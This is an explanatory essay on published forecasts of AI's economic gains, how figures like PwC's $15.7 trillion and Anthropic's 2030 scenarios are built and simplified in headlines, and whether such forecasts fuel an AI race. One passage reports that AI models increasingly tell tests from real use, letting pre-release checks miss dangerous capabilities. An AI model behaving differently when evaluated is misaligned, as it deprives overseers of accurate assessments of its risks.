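# How Published Forecasts of AI's Economic Gains Shape the AI Race

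## The forecasts, the race and the claim that joins them

A growth forecast for artificial intelligence (AI) is a published estimate of how much the technology will raise economic output or productivity by a stated date. Banks, consultancies, international organisations, university economists and AI companies all publish them. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, puts the range of estimates at 0.1% to 30% of extra growth a year over the next decade. In the same years, people have come to talk about AI development as a race among companies and between the United States and China.

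One suspicion is that the forecasts help bring about both the growth they predict and the race. If enough ministers and investors believe that AI will add trillions to the economy, they will spend heavily and hurry, each afraid that someone else will get the gains. On this view, the spending and hurry will then produce the growth and rivalry that everyone expected. The story is appealing because each step sounds plausible, but it combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false. Separating them requires a few terms from economics and AI safety research.

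### Output and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the money value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period, usually a quarter or a year. The International Monetary Fund's *Measuring GDP* uses the example of a baker, who adds to GDP when he sells a loaf to a customer but not when he makes the same loaf for his family, although the ingredients he bought still count. Economists correct GDP for inflation to get "real" GDP. If the price of a loaf goes from $4 to $5 and the baker sells as many loaves as before, GDP at current prices rises but real GDP does not.

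Statisticians also count investment as output. When a company builds a data centre, the construction work adds to GDP in the year it happens, even if nobody ever does anything useful with the computers inside. But GDP includes only what a country produces within its own borders, so the chips that an American company imports from Taiwan add to Taiwan's GDP, not America's.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' explainer *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity* illustrates it with firms that dig trenches. Alice's ten workers dig a mile a day by hand. Bob's two workers dig as much with an excavator, so his labour productivity is five times hers.

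Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with all measurable inputs, including machines. Bob's excavator costs as much as eight more workers would, so he and Alice spend the same and dig the same, and their TFP is equal. Carlos's firm has two workers and an excavator just like Bob's, but digs a mile and a half. Its TFP is 50% higher, perhaps because Carlos schedules the work or trains his operators better.

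The bureau's methods handbook, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, connects the two measures with an approximate formula:

$$\text{labour productivity growth} \approx \text{TFP growth} + \omega_K \times \text{growth in capital per hour} + \omega_L \times \text{growth in workforce skills}$$

Here $\omega_K$ and $\omega_L$ are the shares of the value of output that go to capital and to labour. If capital's share is 0.35 and firms buy enough computers to raise capital per hour by 4%, labour productivity rises by about 1.4% with no gain in TFP. Heavy buying of equipment alone can therefore fulfil a forecast of labour productivity, but not a forecast of TFP.

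### Who publishes growth forecasts and who reads them

Consultancies and banks produced the figures that most people have heard. PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, estimated in 2017 that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030. Walsh quotes two later estimates in *A new look at the economics of AI*. The bank Goldman Sachs put the gain at $7 trillion, or 7% of global GDP, over ten years, and the consultancy McKinsey put it at $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year. A gain of 7% over a decade is a little under 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year, which sounds much smaller. In Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, the bank's economists predict that AI will add 0.4 percentage points to American growth by 2034, based on an estimate that it could ultimately automate about a quarter of labour tasks in advanced economies.

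International organisations and university economists mostly publish lower numbers. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, 0.2 from IMF researchers and 0.15 from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a university forecasting group. It also lists 30 from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Not all academics forecast small gains. AI Frontiers contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise American productivity by 0.71% in total over ten years, with Anton Korinek, some of whose scenarios reach 18% GDP growth a year.

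A scenario sets out what would happen if certain assumptions held, and its publisher does not promise that they will. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) describes OECD estimates of this kind for seven high-income countries, with separate figures for slow, medium and fast adoption of AI. Readers can easily mistake a scenario for an unconditional forecast, which is the forecaster's best estimate of what will happen.

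Those readers include treasuries, central banks and legislatures. AI Frontiers argues that every budget, pension promise and tax reform is an implicit bet on one of the forecasts, whether or not its drafters know this. A government that borrows against an AI boom that never comes could end up in a debt crisis, and one that plans for modest growth but gets explosive growth could face mass unemployment with no retraining in place. The US Federal Reserve already looks at labour productivity when it sets interest rates. Investors, company boards and journalists read the same figures. Official growth projections have not generally followed the higher AI estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the economists it surveyed expect faster GDP growth in 2030 than most government agencies and private forecasters, whose projections tend to be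 closer to 2%.

### Race dynamics

Race dynamics are behaviour in which rivals speed up or cut safeguards because each fears that the others will reach the goal first. The term doesn't cover ordinary competition, such as two companies working fast because customers want the product.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, analysed the race between companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Careful development takes money and time, because a company has to collect better data, test the system, study its likely social effects and sometimes shelve a product that would have sold. The lost time hurts a company most where the first to release can lock in customers and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers. Suppose two companies each plan three months of safety testing. One cuts its testing to a month to gain a two-month lead, and the other does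 the same to catch up. Neither is now ahead, and each releases a system with a third of the testing it wanted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this a race to the bottom. Economists would call it a collective action problem, since both companies would have preferred an agreement that neither would cut testing.

Companies do not always end up there. Askell and colleagues point out that late entrants sometimes do better than pioneers, because they can copy the pioneer's research and enter a market whose rules are clearer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) similarly notes that liability, coordination and the commercial benefits of a reliable product can all alter the outcome. Askell and colleagues also think that companies may compete indefinitely just to stay ahead, and that the pressure on safety remains as long as the lead is worth something and the gap is small.

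States compete for power as well as money. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, trace the danger of an AI race to a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could dominate the others. By AGI they mean AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The belief can do damage even if it is wrong. If each government sees the other's AI programme as a bid for dominance, each will respond with a bigger programme and both will end up less secure, which scholars of international relations call a security dilemma. Rendall and colleagues also note that analysts since Thucydides have treated uneven growth between states as a cause of war. This is one way a growth forecast could become a security worry, since a minister can read it as a forecast of which state will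 be stronger.

The race would matter less if safeguards were robust. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that over 100 experts helped to produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that developers' pre-release tests could miss dangerous capabilities, partly because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. A company that delays a release to do more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. Countries face a similar choice, according to the review, particularly when they think other countries are not adopting similar measures.

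A race can weaken rules as well as testing. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts over several rounds, one participant wrote that race dynamics feed directly into lobbying for deregulation. That is one person's comment, but the reasoning is easy to follow. A company that fears being overtaken has a stronger motive to fight a rule that slows it down, and it can use the same argument with politicians who fear their country will be overtaken.

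Rivals also have less reason to cooperate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that race rhetoric and strategic competition may undermine cooperation over responsible development. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, gives a small example. Data on how much AI is speeding up research inside the leading laboratories could give outsiders early warning of a sudden jump in capability, but each laboratory may hesitate to collect or share that data on its own, for fear of competitors and regulators.

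### The claim in four links

Sarma and colleagues also give the general idea behind the suspicion, which they call reflexivity: publishing a forecast can change the thing forecast. Optimistic forecasts draw in funding and talent and signal urgency to regulators, and all of that may speed up development. They have in mind forecasts of when AGI will arrive. To carry the idea over to forecasts of economic growth, and from there to a race, four things have to be true:

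1. Decision-makers take up the forecast.
2. It changes what they do.
3. The change is competitive: they speed up or cut safeguards out of fear of a rival, and do not merely spend more.
4. The change brings about what was forecast.

A finance minister might read that AI will add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth by 2035, quote the figure in a speech, and spend money on data centres that would otherwise have gone to railways. This is not yet a race. It becomes one if the minister also drops a planned safety test for new AI systems because a neighbouring country is about to open its own data centres and might attract the companies first. If these decisions then produce the extra 1.5 points, the forecast will have helped cause both the race and the growth it predicted.

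The link between the forecast and the minister's decision could have broken at any point. The minister might never have seen the figure, or might have had good reason to ignore it, since Sarma and colleagues rate economic impact forecasts as a "low" robustness signal and say that the disciplines involved have reached no consensus. Or the minister might have quoted it to support a decision already made. Uptake (someone in power cites the forecast) is much easier to observe than influence (someone in power does something different because of it). Sarma and colleagues also say that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast may act differently because they have different aims, budgets and appetites for risk.

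AI spending can also rise alongside growth forecasts even when the forecasts didn't influence it. An impressive new model might lead a bank to raise its growth estimate and a minister to raise the AI budget in the same month, though the minister would have raised it without the bank's estimate.

A forecast's influence can also stop at the competitive step. A government that takes a high forecast seriously might respond by spending more on training nurses to use AI tools or helping small firms buy them, without speeding up to compete with anyone or dropping a safeguard.

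The last link fails if the money is spent and the growth doesn't follow, or if the growth would have happened anyway, because a forecast is self-fulfilling only when people acting on it make it come true and it would not have come true otherwise. A data-centre boom makes this harder to judge. Construction raises GDP while it lasts, but Goldman Sachs' economists based their figure on the automation of tasks, so growth from construction is not what they predicted.

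The strong form of the claim is that growth forecasts cause a race and that the race makes the forecasts come true. It fails if any link fails. Someone who thinks each of the four links is 80% likely, given that the earlier ones hold, should put the probability of the whole claim at about 41%. Weaker claims can survive a broken link. If forecasts reach ministers and make them race, and the growth never appears, the strong claim is false, but the race still affects safety.

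### The growth and the race are different things to fulfil

The phrase "self-fulfilling AI forecasts" could mean that output rises as predicted because people believed the prediction, or that rivals race because they believed a race was on. Each can happen without the other.

AI could bring economic growth with very little racing. AI Frontiers describes a disagreement between Goldman Sachs and the OECD that is largely about how fast the rest of the economy, including hospitals, can adopt AI given its regulations, liability rules and old habits. An optimistic forecast might speed adoption by persuading hospital managers to buy the software. A hospital that adopts an AI tool for reading scans does not stop a hospital across the border from doing the same, so both countries could gain.

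A race could also start and run for years without the forecast growth. A few companies or governments need only believe that their rivals are moving, and they can act on that belief within months, long before anyone can check a GDP figure for 2035. A forecast of output does not in itself include a prediction that rivals will race. Commentators and politicians add the claim that others are already racing and will win if we pause, and that is the prediction that might fulfil itself. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) treats the risks of the race narrative separately from the risks of an actual race. An anthology from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge (2026) objects that the narrative can obscure the political, economic and institutional realities that shape the technology.

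Askell and colleagues noticed a small instance of the problem in their own work. To keep their analysis simple, they assumed that AI companies care only about profit. They did not believe this, and they warned that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. A company that expects its competitors to cut corners has a reason to do the same, whatever economists have forecast.

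## How a headline figure for AI and growth is made

Economists estimate AI's contribution to growth in four main ways. They can feed assumptions about AI into a model of the whole economy, multiply the share of work AI could do by the money it would save, set out several possible futures without choosing among them, or ask a panel of people what they expect. Each method produces a percentage, and a reader who sees only that figure can't tell which method produced it. A minister who reads that AI will add 14% to GDP may therefore act on a number that its publisher didn't intend as a prediction.

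### PwC's $15.7 trillion

The $15.7 trillion figure comes from PwC's June 2017 report *Sizing the prize*, which also gave it as a world GDP "up to 14% higher" in 2030. The sum, in 2016 prices, was more than the combined output of China and India at the time.

The 14% is the difference between two projections of world GDP in 2030, one with the new AI and one without. PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018), the technical report that followed, starts from a world GDP of about $75 trillion in 2016 and projects $114 trillion for 2030 without the new AI. Adding $15.7 trillion makes nearly $130 trillion. That raises average growth over the fourteen years from about 3% a year to about 4%.

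PwC produced its headline figure in three steps. Its economists first estimated how much AI raises output per worker, using productivity statistics and an earlier PwC study of which jobs machines could take over. Next, PwC and Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, listed nearly 300 uses of AI and scored each on criteria such as how much it would improve a product, tailor it to the buyer or save the buyer time. Finally, the economists put both sets of results into a computable general equilibrium model, a large set of equations describing how households, firms and governments trade with one another. In the model, one party's spending is always another's income. If AI makes trucking cheaper, for example, food prices fall, shoppers spend the savings on other things, and some displaced drivers find work producing them. The economists solve the equations once with AI and once without, and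 the headline figure is the difference between the two results.

Of the $15.7 trillion, $9.1 trillion comes from consumers, who buy more because AI improves products and because new firms enter the market and push prices down. The other $6.6 trillion comes from workers producing more per hour. The consumer part is harder to check. PwC's economists wrote that product quality was the most challenging factor to turn into model inputs, because there was little quantitative research to go on.

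PwC did test some of its assumptions. With a 35% smaller benefit from product quality, the gain fell only to $15.2 trillion. With a slow start and a later surge in adoption, it was $14.2 trillion, and if the world took until 2040 to reach the adoption expected for 2030, it was $11.2 trillion, or 9.8% of GDP. "Up to 14%" therefore describes the highest of four runs, but even the full range is narrow for a technology whose effects other economists put at under 1% to many times PwC's figure.

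*Sizing the prize* has a box beside its regional results titled "Net effect of AI, not growth prediction". In it PwC warned that the gain might not show up in future growth figures, for two reasons. Trade disputes, financial busts or wars could cancel it out, and nobody knows how much of the gain is extra. PwC's version of 2030 without new AI assumes that technology keeps improving at its historical average, which already includes the effects of past inventions such as computers and the internet. If those older inventions are now contributing less, AI might only keep growth at its usual rate. World GDP in 2030 would then be $114 trillion, the same as the baseline, even though AI had contributed a great deal. PwC said the extra gain was very difficult to separate out, and asked readers to treat the result as the potential size of a prize and not as an estimate of growth. In the 2018 report,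 however, its economists assumed that AI adopted after 2017 would have an above-trend effect, which does imply faster growth up to 2030.

### What went into PwC's 2025 scenarios

PwC published a new forecast eight years later, with three scenarios instead of one main result. *AI adoption could boost global GDP by an additional 15 percentage points* (2025), a press release, gives gains by 2035 of 15%, 8% and 1%. In the best case, companies deploy AI responsibly and the public trusts it. In the worst case, they use it recklessly, things go wrong, and businesses lose faith in it.

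PwC's methods document, *Value in motion*, gives an unusually candid account of where the numbers came from. In workshops, staff and outside experts wrote imaginary headlines from the future to work out what each scenario might be like. They then simulated companies that behave responsibly, typically or recklessly. They rated the strength of each link in the simulation in T-shirt sizes from extra small to extra large, with each size having twice the effect of the one below. In the best scenario about two-thirds of companies behave responsibly, and in the worst about two-thirds do no more than the law requires. PwC's own specialists supplied these proportions, which do not come from data.

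PwC put the results into another general equilibrium model and assumed that adopting AI would raise a firm's productivity by 33% in the best scenario, 17% in the middle one and 1% in the worst. The resulting gains were 15%, 8% and 1%. Other inputs also differ between the scenarios, but the gains closely follow the productivity assumption. PwC drew its range from published studies of firms, but the exercise is not evidence that reckless use would wipe out nearly all of the gain, because PwC assumed that at the start.

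The 15% also depends on the choice of baseline. To avoid counting AI twice, PwC first cut ordinary projections of economic growth by 20%, a figure it took from a 2011 publication. If a country was projected to grow 3% a year, the cut lowers that to 2.4%. PwC says its best scenario adds about one point a year, which brings growth to 3.4%, only 0.4 points above the original projection. On the same scale, the middle scenario adds roughly half a point and leaves growth a little under the original 3%. Because the 15% is measured from the reduced baseline, adding it to an official forecast counts part of the gain twice.

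PwC also reported that physical damage from climate change could leave the world economy nearly 7% smaller in 2035 than it would otherwise be. The journal *Nature* later retracted the paper behind that estimate. PwC noted the retraction in December 2025 and pointed out that the climate adjustment was the same in all three scenarios, so a correction would not change the differences between them.

### Multiplying tasks by savings

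Another method uses a one-line formula instead of a model of world trade. The formula comes from Hulten's theorem, which holds that when a technology makes one activity cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by that activity's share of GDP times the proportional cost saving. If haircuts make up 1% of GDP and better clippers cut their cost by 10%, TFP rises by 0.1%.

Daron Acemoglu applied this to AI in 2024. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, an economist's running list of such estimates, sets out the inputs. About 20% of tasks in the American economy were exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or help with them. Companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all tasks. On each, the company would save 27% of its labour costs. Labour is only part of the cost of a task, and the factor that takes these numbers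 to Acemoglu's result is about 0.57:

$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.57 \approx 0.0071$$

This is a gain of 0.71% over the decade, or about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu considered even this too high, because the early evidence on savings came from tasks that are easy to learn, and he expected AI to do worse at tasks where success depends on context. AI Frontiers contrasts computing a tax return, where anyone can check the answer, with diagnosing a patient's cough, where a doctor may not know for weeks whether she was right. After allowing for the harder tasks, Acemoglu put the gain below 0.53%.

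Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani had published Goldman Sachs' far larger figure, 7% of world GDP, the year before. They went through a US government database of more than 900 occupations, judged that AI could do 13 of 39 types of work activity up to a moderate level of difficulty, and concluded that it could substitute for up to a quarter of current work. They didn't use Acemoglu's formula, but changing his inputs one at a time, and keeping each change, shows what it takes to get from his answer to theirs:

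| Change to the calculation | Exposed tasks | Share automated | Labour cost saved | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Raise exposure to Goldman Sachs' quarter of work | 25% | 23% | 27% | 0.9% |
| Assume firms automate all of it | 25% | 100% | 27% | 3.8% |
| Measure labour productivity, not TFP (multiply by 1.5) | 25% | 100% | 27% | 5.8% |
| Raise the saving to a third | 25% | 100% | 33% | 7.1% |

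The multiplier of 1.5 comes from the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and reflects the extra equipment that firms buy once AI makes it worth having. It changes what the calculation measures without changing the assumptions about AI. Raising adoption, the share of exposed tasks that firms automate, from 23% to 100% more than quadruples the estimate, while no other change raises it by more than half.

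For the United States alone, Goldman Sachs' economists expected a gain of more than 7%, with labour productivity rising by about 15%, or 1.5 points a year for ten years. If the other inputs are the same as in the last row, the formula gives 15% when firms save about 70% of the labour cost of each task. A saving that large is plausible only if AI mostly replaces workers rather than just helping them.

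The two estimates also cover different decades. Acemoglu's ten years began in 2024, while Briggs and Kodnani's begin only after widespread adoption. They noted that past productivity booms had started about twenty years after the breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses were using the technology. Both estimates could therefore be right, Acemoglu's for the decade to 2034 and Goldman Sachs's for a later one, but a headline that gives both as gains "over ten years" leaves out the difference in timing.

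Other economists have changed the inputs too. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's researchers kept Acemoglu's 23% but assumed AI would affect about 40% of GDP. Doubling exposure in his formula gives 1.4%, and they published 1.5% by 2035. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's paper with one from the same year by Aghion and Bunel, who used the same formula. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points of extra TFP growth every year. His was 0.71% for the whole decade, so theirs is nearly ten times as large.

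The task formula leaves out gains from better product quality and new products, as Penn Wharton's researchers warned about their own estimate. PwC's model includes these gains, and they make up more than half of its total for 2030. The formula may therefore miss something large, but PwC's economists had little research on which to base their inputs. Neither choice is obviously wrong, and neither would matter much if readers knew which one was used to produce the figure.

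### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published scenarios for the American economy. Its page *What will our economic future look like?* gives US GDP in 2030 as $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion or $44.4 trillion at 2025 prices, depending on the scenario. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Its first author, Anton Korinek, now works at Anthropic, and his earlier scenarios reached 18% growth a year.

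| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35% | 57% | more than 100% |
| US GDP | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

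The full model has dozens of equations, including some for how laid-off workers look for jobs, but its core is the task formula. In the extreme scenario, AI affects 50% of tasks, firms use it for 60% of those, and the gain on each is 0.80 in logarithms. Multiplying these three numbers by labour's 60% share of income gives 14.4%, compared with a 13.4% rise in TFP in Korinek and colleagues' full model. In the modest scenario, both methods give 0.7%. Most of the remaining gain in GDP comes from extra capital, because firms buy more equipment when AI makes it more useful.

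The amount of capital bought is another assumption, and it does not vary between the scenarios. The extreme scenario added 21% to GDP when Korinek and colleagues assumed that capital was scarce, and 43% when they assumed an unlimited supply at a constant price.

They also give a starting point for judging how far each scenario has to go. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of tasks and people used it for a tenth of those, so about 1.4% of the economy's tasks involved AI. That share would have to reach 4% by 2030 in the modest scenario and 30% in the extreme one, a more than twentyfold rise in three and a half years. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves, along with fast adoption. Some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one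 was already too low given the data.

Korinek and colleagues write that the scenarios "are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them", but a forecast needs probabilities. Someone who gives the modest scenario a 60% chance, the substantial one 30% and the extreme one 10% should expect AI to add about 6.7% to GDP by 2030. If she lowers the extreme scenario to 1% and raises the modest one to 69%, her forecast drops to 3.9%. The model provides no basis for choosing between these sets of probabilities. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two would show how quickly capabilities were rising and spreading. But the three paths stay close together until the end of 2027, so early data may do little to distinguish them.

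Anthropic also surveyed 10,980 American adults, asking when AI would manage particular tasks, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. Respondents were not asked to forecast GDP; the economists ran their answers through their model instead. The median result was a GDP 8.6% higher in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. About three in ten respondents thought AI would save no time even on a task suited to it, and about half thought it would cut the time by at least half.

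### Asking experts directly

The Forecasting Research Institute asked people for growth rates instead of using a model. Between October 2025 and February 2026 it surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 forecasters with outstanding records in prediction tournaments, and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave unconditional forecasts for 2030 and 2050. They also estimated how likely slower, moderate and rapid AI progress were, and forecast what would happen to the economy if progress was rapid.

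The researchers defined these scenarios by what AI can do and left the economic results open. In the moderate one, AI can finish coding tasks that would take a person five days and run research laboratories semi-autonomously. In the rapid one, it can manage a company as well as a competent chief executive, and robots can do nearly all household and industrial work faster than people. On average, the economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance of best matching AI in 2030 and the rapid one 14%.

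In the Forecasting Research Institute's working paper, the median unconditional forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year, compared with the usual projections of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. If AI progressed rapidly, the experts expected about 4%. The economists' figure was 3.5%, a rate the United States last sustained for ten years from 1992 to 2001. The economists were far from sure, and their 80% ranges for growth in 2050 under rapid progress ran from 1% to 7%.

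Most of these economists believed that machines might soon run companies, yet expected growth at a rate already seen in the 1990s. Some pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others cited ageing populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and expand chip supply. The researchers found that the experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that AI insiders and economists still disagree widely even when they have an incentive to find common ground.

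The survey's great advantage over the scenarios is that its forecasts can eventually be checked against actual growth. But respondents gave reasons rather than calculations, so the survey can't show why growth should be 2.5% and not 3%. It also predates the spring of 2026, and AI has advanced quickly since. The experts' own numbers suggest this may matter less than it seems, because their forecast would rise only from 2.5% to about 4% even if rapid progress were certain.

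The economists also estimated that a "Manhattan Project for AI", with about $120 billion a year in federal money for research and infrastructure, would add 0.2 percentage points to growth by 2030. They gave the same estimate for a programme to retrain workers leaving jobs at high risk of automation, which 72% of them supported.

### The case against double-digit growth

People inside AI companies often give much higher numbers. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, collect several before arguing against them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said AI could push growth to 10 or 15% a year. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the coming decade could see 30% a year or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the post. If each doubling took a year,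 growth would be 100% a year.

Ben Moll and Alex Imas call themselves extremely bullish on AI and believe that the explosion in capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening. But they argue that capabilities turn into GDP slowly and with long delays. They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, which would still be about double the usual American rate. They also point out that Anthropic's own economists get double-digit growth only in their extreme scenario.

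A simple example shows why the speed of automation matters so much for annual growth. Suppose every product needs equal hours of two kinds of work, and AI takes over one kind completely at no cost. The workers who did it move to the other kind, and output doubles but then stops rising because people still do the half that AI can't. If the doubling takes ten years, it adds about 7 percentage points to annual growth, compared with less than 5 if it takes fifteen.

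Now suppose AI takes over only 30% of the work. Output can rise by at most 43%, which is 20% a year if the change takes two years and 2.4% a year if it takes fifteen. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in its GATE model, growth may pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, a larger effect at that stage than the researchers expected. GATE is far more detailed than the toy model and includes enormous investment in computing. But the toy model shows that someone can accept the 30% and reject the 20% by expecting the change to take longer. It also leaves out new machinery and faster research, either of which could lift output past the 43% ceiling, so anyone who expects AI to speed up invention will find Moll and Imas too cautious.

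Musk has also made a forecast that people can check soon. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026) quotes his guess, from September, that AI would roughly double American growth in 2027, from about 2% to about 4%. That is the low end of Moll and Imas's baseline, although theirs covers the next decade or so and his covers only 2027.

### From the report to the headline

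PwC launched its 2017 report at a meeting of the World Economic Forum in China. The Forum's website published an article by Chainey (2017) titled *The global economy will be $16 trillion bigger by 2030*. The headline changed PwC's "could be up to" to "will be" and rounded $15.7 trillion up to $16 trillion. Its phrase "bigger by 2030" also suggested growth from 2017, when PwC's figure was the gap between two scenarios for 2030. fDi Intelligence's *PwC AI is a global economy game changer* said that PwC "predicts" that AI "will boost" world GDP by 14%, although PwC had put "not growth prediction" in the title of a box.

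*The Potential Economic Impacts of AI* (2018), a literature review from the AI Forum of New Zealand, kept the word "could" but described the $15.7 trillion as a 14% boost to today's output. That sum is about 21% of the $75 trillion the world produced in 2016. The 14% is correct only relative to PwC's projection of output in 2030.

PwC contributed to the confusion. Its report has "+14%" in large type at the front and the warning several pages later, and the web summary of *Sizing the prize* gives the main figures without the warning. The $15.7 trillion is the gain in the single year 2030, but the summary describes it as AI's total impact "in the period to 2030", which sounds like a sum over many years. PwC's 2025 press release opened with the 15% scenario and put the 8% and 1% scenarios at the end of the second paragraph.

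Within a few days, headlines had simplified Anthropic's scenarios in the same way. The headline of Ferreira (2026), *Anthropic says AI can boost U.S. GDP by 32%*, on Tom's Hardware, gave the gain as 32% "in four years". But 32% is how much higher GDP would be in 2030 than it would be without AI, and in the extreme scenario GDP grows by 40% between mid-2026 and 2030. The headline of *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030*, on Tom's Guide, continued with "the economy gets 32% richer" and included no condition. Readers had to open the article to find the substantial scenario.

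By October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026) was attributing a GDP of about $44 trillion to "one internal AI model", as if an AI system had calculated it. The figure matches the extreme scenario, which economists calculated from assumptions they had chosen. A week later, EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) gave more context. The line under its headline made clear that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, was talking about "singularity-like conditions", and the article also reported a Forecasting Research Institute finding that about 80% of each group the institute asked expected the end of 2030 to look much like 2026. Axios also kept the condition, opening its article with "if".

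Specialists also drop the conditions attached to forecasts, usually when they try to compare estimates. Cunningham's list puts Acemoglu's forecast in a column for extra growth per year, beside Korinek's earlier 18% and Epoch AI's 30%, but Korinek's figure is total growth in a scenario. AI Frontiers drew similar estimates on one chart of American GDP by applying Epoch AI's growth rate for the whole world to the United States, taking the middle of any range and assuming 2% growth without AI. The 30% at the top of the chart's range comes from GATE, whose designers meant it for qualitative insight. Ege Erdil, its lead author, has written that he does not predict average growth of 30% in the United States over the next ten years.

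## Self-fulfilling, self-defeating and performative forecasts

Someone who believes one of these headlines may buy shares, vote for a larger research budget or drop out of a course that leads to a job AI is supposed to take over. If enough people act this way, the forecast changes the future it describes. Economists and sociologists have argued about this problem since the 1920s and gave fairly exact meanings to words that people now use loosely. In arguments about AI, "self-fulfilling" often means only that a forecast had some effect, but originally it meant that the forecast made itself true.

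### Merton's bank run and Biggs's test

The sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) tells a story set in 1932 about the Last National Bank, which is flourishing and has plenty of cash. One Wednesday a false rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, and factory workers queue to withdraw their savings. The queue frightens other depositors, who join it. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the withdrawals make the rumour true, and the bank fails by Thursday night.

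Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads to new behaviour, which then makes the belief true. The original error is hard to expose afterwards, because someone whose false rumour caused a bank to fail can point to the failure as proof. By contrast, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. In a footnote, Merton named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour in a way that makes it fail. Most writers now call it self-defeating.

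Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, turned Merton's definition into something a researcher can check. Suppose a teacher believes that a pupil is gifted, so she gives her harder work and more encouragement, and the pupil does well. The belief is a self-fulfilling prophecy if the pupil would have done badly had the teacher thought her mediocre. If she would have done well anyway, the belief did not produce the result. Biggs also relaxed Merton's requirement that the belief start out false, because sometimes there is no fact to be wrong about. When police charge an unruly crowd that they believe is violent and the crowd fights back, nobody can say whether it was "really" violent beforehand. The belief is still self-fulfilling if the crowd would have gone home had the police held back.

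Biggs added that at least some of the people involved must misunderstand what happened. The depositors think the bank was unsound all along. British drivers, however, know that they keep to the left only because they expect others to, so Biggs counts driving on the left as a convention.

Biggs's test also rules out beliefs that serve only as excuses. Merton argued that white Americans denied Black Americans a decent education because they thought them less able, and that the poor schooling then produced the poor results they expected. Biggs suspects that hatred and fear came first and that the belief was a rationalisation. If so, correcting the belief would not have improved the schooling, and the case fails the test. A growth forecast would fail for the same reason if a government already wanted to subsidise data centres and then looked for a forecast to justify the subsidies.

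Research on real cases suggests that self-fulfilling prophecies exist but are weaker than folklore suggests. Experimenters have picked pupils at random and told their teachers that these pupils showed special promise. Under the most favourable conditions, about 63% of the chosen pupils scored above the median of the others on IQ tests, compared with the 50% expected if the label had made no difference. Biggs found little evidence that bank runs often destroyed solvent banks, even in the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting for Merton's story. The Chicago banks that failed already differed in condition from the survivors before the panic, and solvent banks could survive because large depositors, who were better informed, did not withdraw their money.

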